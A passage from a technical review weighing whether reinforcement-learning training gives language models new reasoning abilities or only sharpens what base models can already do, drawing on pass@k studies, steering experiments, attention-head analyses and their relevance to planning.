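To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful traces on the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and for 5 of 6 AIME problems. In one published example, the task is to find how many of 900 people own all four of certain items. The base model first gets a negative number, writes that this is impossible, and tries other approaches until it reaches the correct answer, 73. A base model can therefore check a result and start again without any training by reward. But the final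 calculation gives one sum as 1,924 instead of 2,024 and another as 805 instead of 905, and the two errors cancel out. Yue and colleagues present the trace as correct, so their standard may have been lenient.

They conclude that a reward-trained model's abilities are limited to those of its base model, and that training often narrows them. The evidence for narrowing is mixed. Of six models, each trained with a different reward algorithm, three scored slightly above the base model at 256 attempts on the new competition problems, and all six did on an easier test. The clear losses came with longer training, as expected from the theoretical result that reward makes a model's outputs less varied. A model trained instead on R1's reasoning traces scored above its base model at every number of attempts, so supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning can extend what a model can solve.

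### Longer and broader training by reward

The best-known reply is ProRL, an Nvidia method that trains a small model with reinforcement learning for thousands of steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It uses a KL term to keep the outputs varied, but periodically resets the term's reference model. Its developers argued that training this long lets the model solve problems that the base model cannot solve even in a great many attempts.

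Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had worked on ProRL, tested that claim on ProRL's released models in *The Invisible Leash*. The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already been trained on R1's traces, so it was not a base model trained only to predict text. On a hard graph-coloring task, ProRL raised accuracy on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both models solved every problem. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model solved 28% of problems in one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the ProRL model solved 30% and the starting model 40%.

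On three other puzzles, the starting model still had not caught up with the reasoning model at the largest number of attempts tried. One was a larger graph-coloring task, and another required inferring a rule from rows of colored cells. The third, boxnet, is a planning problem. The model directs robot arms, each confined to one square of a grid, to pass colored boxes along to matching targets. The boxnet result is the best evidence in this dispute that training by reward can extend planning ability.

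Across 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved only 48 that the starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Chance accounts for some of these changes, since a model that solves a problem once in n attempts on average will fail all n attempts about 37% of the time. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses.

Some losses may come from trying too few solutions during training. ProRL used 16 attempts per problem, and its progress stopped after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued from that point with 512 attempts per problem, and scores in mathematics began to rise again. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 15% of batches of 16 attempts will contain at least one success, compared with 99% of batches of 512. *BroRL* also shows mathematically that a training step can lower the probability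 of correct answers missing from the batch. This effect shrinks as the batch grows, and in the paper's simulation it disappeared with very large batches.

More attempts do not help if none of them succeeds. To address this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of a model's ability, fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and then trained it by reward. They did this three times. Averaged over five models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary training by reward lowered it by 0.5. The improvement can't be credited to reward alone, because the stronger model's solutions introduced outside ideas.

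Other studies report smaller effects. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models partway through pretraining, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on school mathematics. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave tool-using models 64 attempts per problem. On each of two kinds of agent task, the reinforcement-trained model solved five problems that the original model missed and missed one that the original solved, a difference that could be due to chance. On mathematics, which the reinforcement learning did not cover, each model solved three problems that the other missed.

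### Tests with known ingredients

It is hard to say whether a large model has learned something new when nobody knows everything in its training data. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, avoided the problem by teaching small models two artificial operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. The test problems required two to four operations in sequence, and a program checked every intermediate string. The table gives pass@64 before and after training by reward:

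| What the model had practiced | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Moving digits only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% |
| Both, plus 100 examples of sequences | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% |
| Both, plus 300 examples of sequences | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% |

In the second row, before training by reward, both models performed each operation almost perfectly but solved no test problems. Qwen learned nothing from the reward. Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those few successes were apparently enough for it to start learning.

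Qu argues that the two sides of the dispute have studied different situations. If a model sometimes produces complete solutions already, reward mostly makes them more frequent. If it has the separate skills but hardly ever combines them, reward can produce large gains no matter how many attempts the model is allowed, provided that a few successes occur. If a skill is missing, the model has to learn it through other training first. This fits the Countdown experiment, in which Llama improved as much as Qwen only after fine-tuning on traces that showed the right habits.

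*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can create strategies a model didn't have before. The model in the study learned to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules. For example, if the rules allow it to replace "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", it can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The task was to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would have exceeded that limit.

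The base model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest problems. After training by reward, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had begun to merge steps, for instance going straight from "bae" to "a", and it reused these shortcuts across problems. Its reward training did not include the two hardest levels, so the shortcuts carried over to longer problems.

The base model had learned the rules, and with a higher token limit it might have solved the same problems one step at a time. Training therefore taught it a shorter way to solve problems that it may already have been able to solve. o1 and R1 improved while generating far more text than their predecessors, so their gains probably have a different source.

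Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained the model to imitate only its own successful attempts. It improved quickly, then stopped improving, and it wrote many shortcuts that broke the rules. A successful attempt can contain a faulty step that happened to do no harm, and imitation trains the model to repeat it. DeepSeek's method also trains on failed attempts, so it discourages steps that occur more often in failures than in successes. The theorem by Wang and colleagues that equates reward with imitation of successes describes an average over many attempts. When the number of attempts is limited, the failures evidently contain useful information too.

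Shortcuts developed when the base model's earlier training text contained chains of reductions, but hardly developed when the text contained a similar proportion of reductions with fewer in a row.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logical circuits. In 7 of 9 cases, it correctly applied one simplification that its training had never shown or required.

### A base model steered by a reasoning model

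Pass@k measures whether a base model can reach a solution, but not what training changed inside it. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to make base models reason like their reasoning-trained versions without retraining them. They used sparse autoencoders to sort the sentences in each reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 kinds by function. For each kind, they found a steering vector that makes the base model more likely to write such a sentence.

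In the resulting hybrid, the base model writes the text while the reasoning model reads along. Whenever the two would choose different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determine which kind of sentence is due, and the program adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. The base model then chooses the token. These are some of the results on 500 competition mathematics problems:

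| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reward only | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% | 5.9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reward only | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's traces | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 23.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Fine-tuning, then reward | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 22.7% |

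On three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the four models trained only by reward, 11% for the four trained on R1's traces, and about 20% for QwQ-32B. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that models trained by reward mainly learn when to use skills they already have, while models fine-tuned on another model's traces learn new skills.

Results varied around the 76% average, which includes two very small models that training had improved only modestly. For the 7B and 32B models, the hybrid recovered about 90% of the gap on school mathematics but only 50 to 60% on competition problems. More seems to be missing from the base model, or from the method, on harder tasks.

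Venhoff and colleagues also argue that so few steered tokens could not carry enough information to reveal the answers. That is doubtful because a few dozen choices among 15 vectors could encode far more than a short number. Their control experiments are more convincing. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap for two of the reward-trained models, but only 20 to 28% when it picked the kind of sentence at random. When the vectors pointed in random directions, the hybrid did worse than the base model. Still, a model that can solve the problem determines when the steering happens throughout, and knowing when to check or change course may be much of what makes problems hard.

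The low figures for the other models also have two possible explanations, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. Fine-tuning may have changed those models' skills, or the method may have failed to find vectors for skills the base model has.

### A shared direction for backtracking

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied one behavior, changing course during reasoning, in one pair of models, Llama 3.1 8B and the version of it that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces. They had both models read the same reasoning traces and recorded the activations 8 to 13 tokens before each change of course. For each model, they subtracted the average activations from these to get one vector. The two vectors were similar (cosine similarity of about 0.74).

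Adding either vector to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding either to the base model did not. The base model therefore represents something that precedes a change of course when it reads someone else's reasoning, but it does not change course itself in response. The vector from the base model does not simply promote the word "wait", and several other kinds of vector had much weaker effects.

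Ward and colleagues describe this as reuse of an existing representation, although the measure only counts words. They caution that the direction is also active in much ordinary text and does not reliably predict where the model will backtrack, so it can be only one part of the mechanism.

The hybrid experiment included the same pair of models and recovered almost none of the gap between them. Together, the two results suggest that the model already had the representation before it was fine-tuned on R1's traces, but had to learn how to use it from that fine-tuning. Similarly, QwQ's base model adapted to the disguised names in Mystery Blocksworld when it was given QwQ's traces.

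Backtracking is of little use to a model that can't choose a good next step. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) reports that before further training, Qwen3-4B made many valid backtracking moves on Blocksworld problems but could not solve them. Fine-tuning on correct solutions alone raised its score to 29%, although the model then hardly backtracked. Fine-tuning that included failed attempts and their corrections raised the score to 50%.

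### Attention heads that emerge during training

The evidence for new structure comes mainly from Park, Jeong and Kang's *Thinking Sparks!* (2025). They estimated which attention heads matter when a model works on AIME problems, then looked for heads that mattered after further training but not before. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they found 32 such heads after training on R1's traces, 34 after their own supervised fine-tuning, and about 20 after training by reward. Heads that appeared during supervised fine-tuning almost always stayed. During training by reward, heads appeared and disappeared as the model's score rose and fell.

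Training adds no heads to the network, so an "emergent" head is one that already existed and has taken on a role in this task. Park and colleagues also studied each model on openings typical of its own answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" for the reasoning models, so some heads may have become active because the text was different.

Disabling the new heads gave inconsistent results. In the smaller model trained on R1's traces, accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 30% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In the 7-billion-parameter version, it rose from 40% to 53.3%. Disabling about ten of the heads found after supervised fine-tuning had a larger effect, bringing scores close to zero. But in the smaller model trained on R1's traces, disabling heads associated with trivia questions also reduced every score to zero, so such a drop does not show that a head is specialized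 for reasoning.

Park and colleagues reach the same main conclusion as Venhoff and colleagues, that training with reward mostly makes better use of what the model already has, while supervised fine-tuning adds more that is new.

### Applying these results to planning

Very little of this evidence comes from planning. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics, programming and questions about images. Cai and colleagues, the hybrid experiment and the study of attention heads mainly used mathematics. Ward and colleagues used prompts from ten categories, but they measured how often the model wrote signs of backtracking, not how well it planned. The experiments with known ingredients used artificial strings and logical circuits. Boxnet and the Blocksworld experiment in *Search, Fail, Recover* did test planning, but the Blocksworld experiment did not involve reward. *CARL* (2026) reports that reward-based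 methods beat supervised fine-tuning on planning benchmarks, but a better score on one attempt is consistent with both sides of the dispute.

The findings of Yue and colleagues apply to o1 only if its base model occasionally writes a correct plan for a disguised problem. GPT-4o solved none of the 600 Mystery problems, but it had only one attempt at each. A model that succeeds on 0.2% of attempts would have a 30% chance of scoring zero on such a test, and with 1,000 attempts per problem it would solve about 86% of them. Running QwQ-32B, the closest available stand-in for o1, and its base model a thousand times on each Mystery Blocksworld problem would show whether that base model occasionally succeeds.

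The hybrid result would apply to planning only if steering could trigger the skills that planning needs, such as recording where every block is, in a base model. Venhoff and colleagues note that their categories lean toward mathematics. They also limited every answer to 2,048 tokens, while QwQ wrote about 16,000 on a typical Mystery problem. QwQ is also one of the models for which the hybrid worked poorly.

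Plan length may matter more than any of this. If a base model gets each action right 80% of the time, independently of the others, about 1.2% of its 20-action plans will be correct. In 256 attempts, it has a 95% chance of producing at least one correct plan. For a plan of 100 actions, the chance per attempt is about one in five billion. With repeated attempts, base models might therefore match reasoning models on PlanBench's short problems but never on the competition problems that Corrêa and colleagues used.

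For long plans, it is also harder to distinguish a new ability from a more reliable old one. If training raises the accuracy of each action from 80% to 99.9%, the model is only doing more reliably what it could already do. Yet it would complete about 90% of 100-action plans, which it could not have completed before in any realistic number of attempts.
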